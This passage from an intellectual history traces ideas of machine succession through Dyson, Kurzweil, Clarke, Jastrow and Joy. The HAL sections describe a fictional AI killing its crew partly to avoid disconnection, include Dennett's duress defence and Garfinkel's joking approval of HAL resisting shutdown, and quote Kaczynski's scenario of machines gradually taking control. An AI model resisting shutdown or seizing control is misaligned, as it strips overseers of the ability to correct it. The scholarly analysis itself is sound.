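
Dyson begins his lineage two centuries before Butler, with Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes asked why we should not say that automata have an artificial life, and he reduced reasoning to addition and subtraction, which Dyson notes is all a computer does. Dyson also reads the state in *Leviathan* (1651) as a collective organism with its own intelligence. Hobbes is an odd ancestor for an unplanned mind, because people create his Leviathan deliberately, by agreeing to obey a sovereign.

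Dyson next turns to Erasmus Darwin, Charles's grandfather, who had proposed that all life came from "one living filament". Butler had revived his ideas in *Evolution, Old and New* (1879), quoting him at length to show that Charles had neither started the theory of evolution nor improved it. Long afterward, other writers began to cite Butler himself as a forerunner.

At Wake Forest, Dyson asked whether humanity would stay a single species and whether our separate minds would merge into one. Bernal had raised both possibilities in 1929, and Freeman Dyson had discussed the first in his Bernal lecture. George Dyson named neither man there. According to the philosopher Peter Suber's *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, George Dyson's book does discuss Olaf Stapledon, who acknowledged his debt to Bernal.

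Alan Turing, another of Dyson's main figures, had cited Butler well before Dyson did, so Butler had a place in discussions of computing from the start. Turing listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in the bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the paper in which he proposed his test for machine thought. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he argued that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way that Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. In the novel, however, the machines never take control, because the Erewhonians break them up.

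### How well Dyson supports the thesis

Suber calls the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". He praises the history as the richest he knows on early ideas about machine intelligence, and says Dyson's picture of people and machines evolving together makes the usual stories of stand-alone robots look superficial. Moravec's robots would be among them. Suber complains that Dyson presents the thesis in brief, sometimes oracular reflections at the ends of chapters, with little connection to the evidence before them, though he allows that nobody may yet be able to defend it more fully.

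Other reviewers had similar doubts. Salon found it "never clear" how routers, telephone lines and torrents of data add up to a new intelligent species. Weber thought the discussion of symbiogenesis was often impenetrable. He also noted that Dyson largely ignored contemporary debates about consciousness and intelligence, which he thought wise. Dyson had researched the book through inter-library loan at a small library in Washington state and had interviewed nobody. Weber suspected that temperament would influence readers' verdicts on the thesis as much as the evidence would. The Independent's *Hypewatch* was ruder, calling the book "high-concept pop science".

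These reviewers ask for more evidence, but it is hard to say what would qualify. Barricelli argued that calling evolution unintelligent because it consists of unintelligent births and deaths is like calling a person unintelligent because no single neuron is intelligent. Dyson extends the argument to machines, so that a network isn't necessarily unintelligent just because each computer in it is. The argument is sound, but it only removes a reason for disbelief. Dyson adds that an intelligence might be too slow or too strange for us to recognise, in which case no failure by the network could be evidence against his claim. Cellarius had jokingly protected his argument in much the same way.

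### On the side of nature

Dyson comes closest to taking sides in the sentence about the three players, which Bill Joy later used in a warning about technology. Moravec thought robots would be our children and that we should be glad to make way for them. Dyson, who doesn't call machines our children, told Salon that we feel threatened because we are loyal to our own form of life, and that protoplasm ought to feel threatened by other forms.

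Dyson also said that the arrival of multicellular organisms had been "the end of freedom" for single-celled ones, and that we are now at that stage, which may be good or bad depending on your point of view. The comparison is less gloomy than he makes it sound, because simple organisms survive alongside complex ones, as Fernhout had pointed out about the hydra, and only the cells that joined larger bodies gave up their independence. People who stay out of the network might be in the same position as bacteria, although it is much harder for a person to stay out of an economy than for a cell to stay out of a larger body.

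Manvar and Zafuta take Dyson to believe that global machine intelligence is inevitable. He did write as though it had already begun, but that is not the same as claiming that machines will inevitably succeed humans, and in 2000 he said that nobody can predict a branching process. He was more worried about people. At Wake Forest he said that we learn most intelligence from our culture and that it could quickly atrophy "if life becomes too easy for all of us", whereas Moravec had presented an easy life as humanity's reward for being superseded.

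Dyson didn't conclude that people should stop building the machines. In the same talk he quoted John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century bishop who wrote a book on cryptography and argued that suppressing every invention open to abuse would leave no art or science. Dyson's own precaution was modest. He told Salon that ten thousand years of knowledge about building kayaks was in danger of dying out, and that he wanted to prevent this if he could.

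## Ray Kurzweil: earlier thinkers and the law of accelerating returns

George Dyson said that nobody could predict a branching process, but Ray Kurzweil published dated predictions. Kurzweil was an inventor whose companies had sold a machine that read print aloud for blind people, a music synthesizer and speech-recognition software. He wrote two books about thinking machines in the 1990s, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Both contain a long time line that continues into the future, and comparing the two shows which earlier thinkers he counted as part of the story and how he used them.

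### Two time lines

*Chronology*, the time line in Kurzweil's 1990 book, starts with the dinosaurs and reaches the abacus two entries later. It then covers the history of clocks, calculators, philosophy and computers, including the Dallas police sending a robot into a fugitive's apartment in 1986. It ends with Kurzweil's prediction that between 2020 and 2070 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation.

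In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil reuses many of these entries but starts with the birth of the universe. Quarks, atoms, galaxies, the first cells and the first apes all come before humans, and he calls the earliest use of tools "a new form of evolution". He predicts that computers will routinely pass versions of the Turing test by 2029. In the last entry, many millennia from now, intelligent beings consider the fate of the universe. Over nine years, Kurzweil had gone from writing a history of computing to presenting computing as the latest stage in the history of life, and had replaced a fifty-year window for human-level machines with a date thirty years away.

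### Whom Kurzweil names

Of Butler, Bernal, Clarke and Jastrow, only Clarke appears in either time line, and Moravec and George Dyson are missing from both. Kurzweil mostly chose devices and theorems as the events leading to intelligent machines. He may still have read the missing writers, since the 1999 book also has a long list of suggested readings.

Clarke's entry, under 1968, is about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote with Stanley Kubrick. In the 1990 version, Kurzweil described the computer HAL as able to see, speak, hear and think "like its human colleagues aboard a spaceship". In the 1999 version, he wrote that the idea of such a computer sparked imaginations. Neither version mentions that HAL kills four of the five crew members.

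Kurzweil also cites a few other writers of fiction and satire, and he overlooks their irony as other futurists have overlooked Butler's. For 1726, he records that Jonathan Swift described a machine that would automatically write books. In *Gulliver's Travels*, the machine belongs to a professor at the Academy of Lagado whose pupils turn handles to shuffle words at random, and Swift expects the reader to laugh at the professor. For 1949, Kurzweil writes that George Orwell imagined bureaucracies using computers to enslave the population, although Orwell's Party relies on two-way television screens, informers and police.

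In his 1990 time line, Kurzweil lists Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. In 1999 he adds that she speculated on the ability of computers to emulate human intelligence. She did, but her best-known remark on the subject is that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek is the only author whose plot Kurzweil keeps intact, with robots built as servants who take over the world and destroy mankind. This is the nearest either time line comes to citing a forerunner of machine succession, though Kurzweil lists Čapek mainly for the word "robot".

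Kurzweil's epigraphs are mostly decorative, but they lend his argument some support. He heads the 1990 chronology with a 1913 remark by the French poet Charles Péguy that the world had changed less since Jesus Christ than in the last thirty years. Péguy meant this as a complaint. In 1999 Kurzweil introduces his account of technology with Clarke's three laws. In his version of the first, a scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke had written "a distinguished but elderly scientist" to make fun of eminent men who had stopped keeping up. Without the adjectives, his joke becomes a general rule against sceptics. Clarke set out the laws in *Profiles of the Future*, which also contains his chapter on human obsolescence, but the laws are not about what will succeed humans.

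Kurzweil uses Moravec as evidence that computing power had been growing exponentially since before the transistor. In the first chapter of his 1999 book, he names Moravec, David Waltz of the Nippon Electric Company and himself among those who noticed this in the 1980s. In 1978 Moravec had already extrapolated the falling cost of computing, though only from the 1950s onwards. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) thanks Moravec for reviewing the book's scientific content.

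### Evolution by other means

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolution, and then technology, advances at an exponentially rising pace. In 1999 he derived it from a broader "Law of Time and Chaos", which holds that the time between important events in a process increases with the amount of disorder in it. For example, the universe went through three great changes in its first billionth of a second, but now takes billions of years to go through one. An embryo grows a body within a month, while an adult may wait a decade for the next milestone.

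Kurzweil argues that evolution moves from disorder to order, and that its events therefore come closer together in time. He defines order as "information that fits a purpose", and for living things that purpose is survival. A telephone book twice as thick holds more information but no more order, because the extra names don't make it better at solving a problem.

Kurzweil's argument has four steps. An evolutionary process draws new variations from the disorder around it, so it never runs out of material. It also builds on what it has already achieved, as life did once DNA could record successful designs. Order therefore increases exponentially. Finally, the time between important events shrinks, and valuable products arrive faster and faster.

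Kurzweil calls technology "evolution by other means" because it also relies on a record. The earliest tools were their own record. Later generations wrote their knowledge down and eventually stored it in databases, which he compares to a genetic code. Other animals use tools, but without such a record each generation starts again. He expects machines to design their own successors before long.

Kurzweil's evolutionary framing is at its most ambitious here, and it depends heavily on the word "purpose." An organism that fits its surroundings leaves descendants, whereas a computer that fits its purpose does what customers want, which changes from one decade to the next. Kurzweil doesn't supply the common measure he needs to place a liver and a computer on one rising curve.

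Kurzweil's choice of events is another weakness. He moves from the first cells to animals with many cells, then to mammals, primates and people, and each step takes less time than the one before. But these are the steps that led to humans. Milestones in the ancestry of Fernhout's hydra would become less frequent after the first animals, which would suggest that evolution had slowed down. Kurzweil half admits this when he writes that mammals inherited the Earth, "although the insects might disagree". Any such list also includes too many recent events, because its author remembers them better. His 1999 time line includes products from companies he founded and the publication of the book itself.

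### What a shorter doubling time does

Kurzweil's best answer to the complaint about milestones is a chart of computers, whose speeds and prices anybody can look up. He plotted 49 machines from 1900 to 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. They used five successive technologies: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a scale where each step up multiplies the value by ten, the points fall close to a straight line but curve slightly upwards. A straight line would mean a constant doubling time, so the upward curve means the doubling time is getting shorter. He puts it at three years early in the century, two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and one year at the end.

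The figures in his notes roughly support this. Performance per dollar doubled about every five years between a tabulator of 1908 and a relay computer of 1939, then every two years until 1968, and every nineteen months from there to 1998. Individual machines vary a good deal. IBM's 360 Model 75 of 1966 delivered about a thirty-sixth as much performance per dollar as a small DEC computer of the year before.

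Kurzweil's chart begins with the Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed in the 1830s and never completed. Kurzweil enters it at 1900, when he estimates that engineers could have built it. With this point included, performance doubled a little less than every four years up to 1939, which is closer to his figure of three. He includes the unbuilt engine even though he writes elsewhere in the chapter that dreaming is not inventing "even if the dreams are written down", using Leonardo's drawings of aircraft as his example.

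A shorter doubling time has a large effect on forecasts. Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the human brain, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. About twenty doublings would close a millionfold gap.

| Time for each doubling | Years to gain a factor of a million | Date, starting from 1999 | Delay if the gap is really a hundred times larger |
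|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60 | 2059 | 20 years |
| 2 years | 40 | 2039 | 13 years |
| 1 year | 20 | 2019 | 7 years |

Kurzweil himself starts from a slightly different figure and arrives at about 2020 for a $1,000 computer. The last column shows why he worries so little about his estimate of the brain's computing power. At the fastest rate, an error of a factor of a hundred in that estimate moves his date by seven years, while an error in the rate would move it by decades.

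The table keeps each doubling time fixed. Growth would be much faster if the doubling time kept shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes ten per cent less time than the one before. Twenty doublings would then take less than nine years, and infinitely many would fit into ten. No factory could sustain this, so the doubling time must eventually stop shrinking this way. Kurzweil's forecasts assume slower growth than his law implies, because his notes hold the doubling time at twelve months until 2099. Even so, $1,000 would by then buy a trillion trillion times the computing capacity of a human brain.

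He makes the same point with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. After 32 squares the emperor owes about as much rice as a large field produces. Filling the whole board would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil counts about 32 doublings since the first computers, so he thinks we are entering the second half of the board. In one version of the story the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor loses his head. Kurzweil says it isn't yet clear which outcome we are headed for.

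### Forerunners on a curve

Butler wrote in 1863 that the supremacy of machines was "simply a question of time". He gave no date, and the prediction was as unfalsifiable as the rest of the letter. Kurzweil gave dates, which make Butler's partly joking argument from analogy look like an early and rather imprecise measurement of something that Kurzweil measured properly.

Turing is the only earlier thinker whom Kurzweil explicitly credits with foreseeing the trend. He writes that hardly anyone noticed the exponential growth of computing before the mid-1960s, "although Alan Turing had an inkling of it in 1950". Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon* in a paper published that year. Later writers have credited Butler with similar foresight, though without charting a trend. The Marginalian (2022), a website of literary essays, describes him as "a century and a half ahead of his time", which assumes that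 events were following a set course and that Butler had foreseen it.

Kurzweil also fits such thinkers into a general theory, which divides the life of a technology into seven stages, from precursor to antiquity. In the precursor stage, dreamers contemplate what an inventor will later build. This works well for the phonograph, his main example, but we can identify its precursors only because Edison built one. Calling Butler or Bernal a precursor in this sense assumes that the machines they imagined will be built, which is the point in dispute.

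Kurzweil's curve of additions per second for $1,000 makes it more plausible that someone will be able to build a machine of great capacity, but it does not bear on Butler's or Bernal's ideas about people. Butler, writing as Cellarius, argued that people would come to depend on machines and then to serve them. Bernal described what people might choose to become.

### Merger instead of replacement

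Kurzweil begins the 1999 book by predicting that human beings will no longer be the most intelligent entities on the planet before the next century is over. He takes this back in the next sentence because its truth "depends on how we define human".

In the epilogue, Kurzweil describes what he expects on any planet where a species invents computers. The computers, whose designs are partly copied from their inventors' brains, soon overtake the inventors, who begin putting the machines into their own bodies. The machines take over the brain's work region by region until they have replaced it. He writes that practical and ethical issues will delay this process but "cannot stop it".

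Cellarius and Moravec have machines replace humans, although Moravec lets individuals join them. Kurzweil makes joining them the main course of human evolution. He could have drawn support from Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria", which treats machines as limbs, and from Bernal's idea of gradually rebuilding the brain. Clarke, whom Kurzweil does name, thought machines would replace humans, and Jastrow can be quoted in support of either view.

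The details of Kurzweil's forecast make merger closer to replacement, and less comfortable, than it sounds. For 2099 he assumes a trillion "virtual persons", against roughly ten billion people in the early twenty-first century. At least 99 in every 100 of the minds living then could therefore never have had a human body to merge with. They would claim to be human because engineers had modelled them on humans. People who refused implants would be unable to converse meaningfully with those who had them, which recalls Bernal's suggestion that the old humanity might end up in a zoo.

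Kurzweil's history also suggests that machines will replace people. He writes that several human species once competed, that the most clever and aggressive survived, and that the technologically more advanced group has tended to dominate ever since. He admits that this "may not bode well" once machines surpass us. Merger avoids the problem only if people change as fast as machines do, and he says machines improve far faster than our species does.

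Kurzweil also acknowledges a problem with uploading. He imagines a man who grows up in Brooklyn, has his brain scanned and leaves a copy of his mind running in a computer. The copy remembers Brooklyn and insists that it is him, but the man who walked out of the scanner calls it an impostor. Gradual replacement avoids this dispute because there are never two claimants, but the original person may still be lost, with nobody left to object.

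### Objections and replies

Kurzweil himself raises the most familiar objection, that exponential trends usually end, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they met predators or ran short of resources. He replies that an evolutionary process improves its own means of improving, and that the two things it needs, its own growing order and the disorder around it, are unbounded. He expected that engineers would be unable to make transistors any smaller by about 2020, and that another technology would then take over, as had already happened four times. His candidates include circuits stacked in three dimensions, carbon nanotubes, and optical and DNA computing.

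Four successful handovers are decent evidence that a fifth is possible. Kurzweil's claim that resources are unbounded is much weaker, because a chip factory needs money, electricity and very pure silicon as well as order and disorder. By 2005 he was answering critics under the heading "A Virtually Unlimited Limit", which acknowledges that a limit exists.

Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, was just a set of expectations and goals that the industry worked to meet. Kurzweil replies that computing had been growing exponentially for decades before anyone stated Moore's law, so nobody could have been trying to obey it. This is a good reply to Isaac, but somebody still had to want each of those earlier machines enough to pay for it. The United States government, for example,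 bought tabulators for the census and codebreaking machines in wartime. Since the growth depended on what people chose to buy, it can't show that computing would keep growing exponentially regardless of their choices.

The step from hardware to minds is the hardest part of Kurzweil's argument to defend. He agrees that a computer with the capacity of a brain would not automatically think like one, and he suggests two ways to get the software. Scientists could scan a brain and copy its circuits, or engineers could train large neural networks and have them read all the world's literature. The second is fairly close to how companies later built large language models, and it has held up better than his prediction that cars would be driving themselves in the early 2000s.

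Even so, Kurzweil had no curve for software. He writes that it also grows exponentially but is harder to quantify, and proposes in a note that the Busy Beaver function might measure it. This function gives the largest output that a program of a given size can produce before it stops. Mathematicians have proved that no program can compute its value for every size, so it would be hard to use as a measure.

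Kurzweil qualifies the word "inevitable" a page after using it. He says a species might destroy itself first, through nuclear war, engineered viruses, or tiny self-copying robots that someone fails to switch off. He gives a planet in our position "a better than even chance of making it through", adding that people have always accused him of being an optimist. This is an odd figure for an inexorable process, and only a little higher than the chance Bernal gave his own scheme. Kurzweil's list of things that might stop the merger contains only catastrophes, and leaves out the possibility that people might decide against it.

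### The dates since 1999

Kurzweil set out the law more fully in a 2001 essay, "The Law of Accelerating Returns", and again in *The Singularity Is Near*. In the book he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the fifth of which is the merger of human technology with human intelligence. He puts the Singularity, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, at 2045. He kept 2029 as the year a computer would match human intelligence.

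Kurzweil held to both dates in 2024. The jacket of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still describes the change as something that will happen to us, and includes the question of who we will become "if our minds can be stored and duplicated".

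## Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Jastrow as authorities in the 1990s

Kurzweil also wrote the chapter on speech recognition in *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a collection of essays about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with a foreword by Clarke. Unlike Butler and Bernal, Clarke was alive, famous and still publishing in the 1990s, so he could recommend new books about the future as well as be cited in them.

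In his preface to *The Millennial Project*, Marshall Savage's plan for settling the galaxy, Clarke (1993) happily pointed out that one of its 722 references was his own 1945 paper on communications satellites. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, sent Clarke the manuscript of *Out of Control*, which compares machines with living systems. In *A Blurb From the Past*, Kelly recalls that he chose Clarke as the smartest author he could think of and expected no reply, but he got one. The Foresight Institute's *Robo sapiens*, a web post about a book of robot photographs, includes comments by Clarke and Kurzweil. One comment, probably Clarke's, calls the book mind-stretching and frightening.

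Much of Clarke's authority came from his satellite paper. It described a working system before anybody could launch one, so people reasonably listened to his other forecasts. But being right about satellites is weak evidence about whether machines will replace humans, because he could work out an orbit with known physics and had no comparable theory of minds.

### A birthday party for HAL

In Clarke's novel, HAL becomes operational in Urbana, Illinois, on 12 January 1997. David Stork, a scientist at Ricoh's research centre in California, edited the anthology to coincide with that date. Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind Is Going* (1996) reported that MIT Press was also putting some of the chapters on the Web, and that Clarke's sequel *3001* would follow in March.

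The University of Illinois marked HAL's birthday with a week-long festival called Cyberfest, which included a live webcast interview with Clarke. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois* reports that planning began three years earlier, when the engineering college proposed using the birthday to present Illinois as a leader in computing. MIT held a panel discussion and served a cake decorated with HAL's lens. The film makes HAL five years older than the novel does, and MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday* quotes Stork's view that the novel must be right because nobody, except perhaps NASA, would take a nine-year-old computer into space.

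In *How close are we to creating HAL on Earth?*, Arthur (1996) remarked that the university was celebrating the most terrifying vision of artificial intelligence yet created. The celebrations mostly treated HAL as a target that engineers had missed. In *HAL's Legacy*, a Stanford talk with the same title as the book, Stork (1997) called *2001* the most scientifically precise feature film ever made and compared its "predictions" with the technology of the day.

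### Measuring AI against HAL

Garfinkel (1997), in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, a *Wired* article, went through HAL's abilities one at a time. Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, summarised what the contributors to the anthology thought. Between them they give this picture:

| HAL's ability | What computers could do in 1997 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speech | Recognise 60,000 words, if the speaker paused after each one | HAL's level by 2001 |
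| Reading lips | Cut a speech recogniser's errors by 10 to 50 per cent | None given |
| Seeing | Do each of HAL's visual tasks with a separate program | One general system only after computers acquire common sense |
| Reading emotions | Recognise six facial expressions, including fear and anger | Some postures and gestures by 2001 |
| Understanding | Reason from about two million hand-entered pieces of common knowledge | 10 to 30 years |

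The researchers disagreed most about understanding. Douglas Lenat's company was building Cyc, a program stocked with facts such as "dead people stay dead". Cyc could tell that the planes were flying in "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich", and that Fred was flying in "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zurich". In 1983 Lenat had thought that ten years of such work would enable Cyc to learn English by itself. By 1997 he was hoping for 2001. Roger Schank thought that engineers could already build a machine capable of holding HAL's conversations, if it stuck to subjects for which it had a stock of stories. Marvin Minsky, who had advised Kubrick on the set, said this kind of specialisation had set the field back, and estimated that general intelligence was between four and 400 years away.

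Kurzweil expected a machine with the raw computing power of a brain in about two decades. He suggested that engineers could then scan a brain and copy it, memories included, into a computer, which he called a modest extrapolation. Hubbard observes that HAL would then be a copy of a human, whereas Clarke's HAL never had a human life to copy. Kurzweil had therefore turned the machine successor into a human being copied into a computer, as he would again two years later in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

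Stork told Garfinkel that the hardware HAL needed was probably already available, but that researchers lacked the right software, organisation and learning. This contradicts Moravec, who had blamed slow computers since the 1970s. Garfinkel also thought that faster machines had mainly shown the approaches of the 1960s to be flawed. He began his article expecting breakthroughs within ten years and ended it doubting that anyone would build a sentient machine for another thirty. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram disagreed with both explanations. In *HAL Isn't Here?*, Wolfram (1997) told the Cyberfest audience that HAL's absence was "basically just an accident" that could have gone the other way. If he was right, the growth of computing power would be a poor guide to when thinking machines will arrive.

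Comparing the field with HAL made it look ahead of or behind schedule, but never headed in a different direction. According to Wurth's *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, Stork's main lesson was that the film-makers were optimistic or the field was harder than expected. Both explanations assume that the field is heading toward HAL.

Treating HAL as Clarke's prophecy also credits Clarke with a prediction he rejected. HAL reads the crew's lips through a window and learns that they may disconnect him. Garfinkel reports that Clarke thought no computer would ever read lips, because a picture of a speaker contains too little information, and that he did not want the scene in the film. Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect. Stork's own research gave the scene some support, because adding a picture of the speaker's mouth improved speech recognition, but it did not show that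 a computer could recognize speech from the picture alone.

### Whether HAL was a murderer

The anthology did deal with the killings, in a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the publisher later reprinted with an introduction by Stork (Dennett and Stork, 2020). *Did HAL Commit Murder?* starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, the guilty mind, which requires purposes and beliefs but not feelings. Dennett argues that the chess computer Deep Blue already had simple purposes and beliefs. He calls it an intentional system, meaning that people can explain and predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and has beliefs about the board. But Deep Blue had no beliefs about its own beliefs, which Dennett thinks an agent needs before anyone can hold it morally responsible. HAL has them, since he notices that a situation is new to him and tries to put suspicions out of his mind.

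Dennett decides that HAL could in principle be guilty, then considers the excuses that courts accept from people, leaving the verdict to the jury. HAL might have been insane, since he behaves as though the stress of the mission had unbalanced him. His training might have amounted to brainwashing. Or he might have acted under duress, because the astronauts were planning to disconnect him and he did not know that they could switch him back on. As HAL's defence counsel, Dennett says, he would call the disconnection an assault, because the astronaut Dave Bowman removes HAL's memory units without smashing them.

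This treats HAL as a person on trial rather than as one species displacing another. HAL has no offspring and no ambition to rule, and he kills the crew partly to finish a mission that humans gave him. In the novel, Clarke attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between telling the truth and concealing it. HAL is a poor example of machine succession, but he is a good test of Moravec's plan for a comfortable human retirement. That plan depends on robots obeying the laws built into them, and HAL broke down when he could not follow all of his built-in orders.

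Garfinkel treats the killings as a joke, which works only because readers remember that HAL is dangerous. He describes HAL as defending himself against the crew's "treachery" and wisely refusing to let Bowman back in, and ends by advising readers not to threaten to turn off any thinking machine they build.

### Two reviews in 1999

Early in 1999, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Moravec's *Robot* and *When Things Start to Think*, by Neil Gershenfeld of the MIT Media Lab, had just appeared. *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, columnist Gary Chapman's review of the three books in the Los Angeles Times, opens with Kubrick and Clarke's "indelible image" of HAL as the archetype of the thinking computer. Chapman doesn't mention that HAL kills anyone, though much of the column concerns an Indiana University symposium subtitled "The End of Humanity?", which drew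 more than 300 people.

The books did not convince Chapman, who thought they had failed to answer the philosopher John Searle. Searle argues that computers follow rules for handling symbols, whereas brains grasp what the symbols mean. If his argument is sound, it counts against moving a mind into a computer, because the copy would understand nothing. It is much weaker against the claim that machines will displace us, because a computer that understood nothing could still take people's jobs or lock an astronaut out of his ship.

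Rob Kling, who organised the symposium, objected on economic grounds. He asked whether superintelligent machines grow, spring up or come from companies. Companies build what customers will pay for, and in 1999 manufacturers wanted robot arms for particular jobs, "not HAL", as Chapman puts it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats machines as a species that evolves by itself, but it depends on what customers want, and Moravec expected them to want general-purpose robots once these worked well enough to clean a house. Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas, thought scientists should study the nature of the mind without feeling bound to build everything they learned to build, and compared the knowledge to knowing not to touch a hot stove.

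Later that year, Killheffer (1999) reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec alongside Clarke's collected essays, *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, in the *Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. A lifelong supporter of AI who had cheered for Deep Blue, he found Kurzweil's arithmetic about computing power persuasive and Moravec's account of robots more so, because Moravec knew from experience how hard they are to build. To his surprise, he still could not accept the outcome they described. He complained mainly that neither author properly answers the question "Why would we want to?" Kurzweil argues from inevitability and assumes that people will like what he describes, while Moravec relies on the thought that the robots are our children. Killheffer replied that no species should accept extinction without a fight, and that people might choose not to build such machines, perhaps after reading Moravec.

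He admitted that he was unsure whether this was more than sentiment. His question is still a strong one, because both forecasts depend on what people choose to buy. Moravec could answer that nobody has to want the result as long as enough people want each step, but that would make succession an accident, whereas he presents it as a bequest.

### What became of Clarke's unease

Killheffer used Clarke mainly as a contrast. He admired the essays' humanism and Clarke's habit of asking why people should want a technology, and he quoted Clarke's view that science determines which futures are possible while "human wisdom must decide which are desirable". But in "The Obsolescence of Man" (1962), also in the collection, Clarke predicts that machines will take over and asks why we should expect our species to be immortal when no individual is. Killheffer thought it strange that Clarke, in this essay,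 accepted the prospect as readily as Moravec did.

He then compared two later essays. He saw "The Mind of the Machine", which he dated to 1972, as a compromise in which humans live on a restored Earth while the machines go their own way. In "The Coming Cyberclasm" (1995), Clarke deplores people whom the Sony Walkman has turned into zombies, and imagines a human race that has become inert and dependent on its machines. Clarke concludes that the machines may unplug us, and that it would serve us right.

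Clarke is less calm in the middle essay than this suggests. In that essay, which he had published in Playboy in 1968, he quotes Minsky's doubt about whether we could keep control of intelligent machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke calls the phrase ominous and complains that hardly anybody studying computers had faced it. He warns that people should decide what human beings are for while they still have some control over the rules. He also makes the pleasant future depend on education, writing that unless everyone reaches the level of an average college graduate within fifty years, we have no sporting chance of seeing the year 2200.

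Clarke's concern therefore shifted over the years. In 1962 he saw nothing to regret in humanity's replacement, but in 1995 he was disgusted that people might deserve it. The Walkman listeners resemble the people he had worried about in 1968, with plenty of leisure and empty minds. George Dyson similarly feared that intelligence would atrophy in an easy life. Kurzweil leaves this worry out when he borrows from Clarke.

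### Looking for Jastrow

Jastrow's authority came from his job. When *Time* published his *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* in the late 1970s, it introduced him as director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and noted that computers were part of his daily work. He wrote that the best computers could already follow an argument, ask pertinent questions and compose pleasing poetry and music. This was a generous assessment, since some twenty years later Minsky said at HAL's party that no computer could put things together as well as an average four-year-old.

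The Afflictor blog post *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging* reprints part of Jastrow's 1978 *Penthouse* interview, in which he describes computers as a new form of life made of silicon, hard to damage and essentially immortal. Moravec's *Analog* article came out a year later, so Jastrow could not have taken the idea of silicon life from it.

Jastrow's *The Enchanted Loom* (1983) received serious attention in its day. A palaeontologist who reviewed it for The New York Review of Books conceded that computers were bringing the most profound change in human life since everything from trains to television. One reader's online notes introduce Jastrow as the founder of a NASA institute and call the book vivid, but "downright incorrect in places". His NASA post showed that he knew how scientists used computers, but it did not qualify him to write about the evolution of the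 brain, on which his forecast rested.

There is very little evidence that futurists drew on Jastrow between 1988 and 2000. He does not appear in Moravec's *The Age of Robots* or in Kurzweil's two time lines, and no quotation from him, about his NASA standing or anything else, has been found in a book on machine succession from those years. Only the notes and indexes of *Mind Children*, *Robot*, *Darwin Among the Machines* and Kurzweil's two books could show whether those books cite him.

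If Moravec and Kurzweil left Jastrow out, it was probably because they didn't need him. They had technical reputations and charts of computing power, while Clarke could offer a character readers already knew. Jastrow's idea circulated without his name. In 1999 Chapman summarized Moravec's thesis as carbon-based life building its silicon-based successor, which is almost what Jastrow had told *Penthouse*. Afflictor later described Jastrow as a staunch supporter of the Singularity, although he gave the interview fifteen years before the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay popularized the term.

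## Bill Joy and later readers: the same sources as warnings

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after they had spoken at the same conference. Joy listened while Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle argued about whether robots could be conscious. He had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil had a record of building what he imagined. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out, and Joy felt sure after reading it that Kurzweil was understating the danger. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, he used the books of Kurzweil, Moravec and George Dyson as evidence that people should give up some kinds of research.

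### The passage on the next page

In Kurzweil's book, Joy was most troubled by a long quotation. Its author supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because their decisions work better, though nobody deliberately hands them power and they don't seize it. Eventually society is too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anybody else's labour. It may kill everyone else, persuade them to stop having children, or look after them as one looks after domestic animals.

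Readers learn only when they turn the page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written the passage.

Kaczynski's first case is close to the more sober half of Butler's argument in *Erewhon*, where people depend on machines too heavily to give them up and the servant gradually becomes the master. His comparison of future humans to domestic animals recalls the letter Butler signed "Cellarius". These are only resemblances, and Joy does not mention Butler, Bernal or Jastrow. The closest he comes to Butler is naming Dyson's book, which takes its title from Butler's phrase "Darwin among the machines".

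### Moravec and the two Dysons as witnesses

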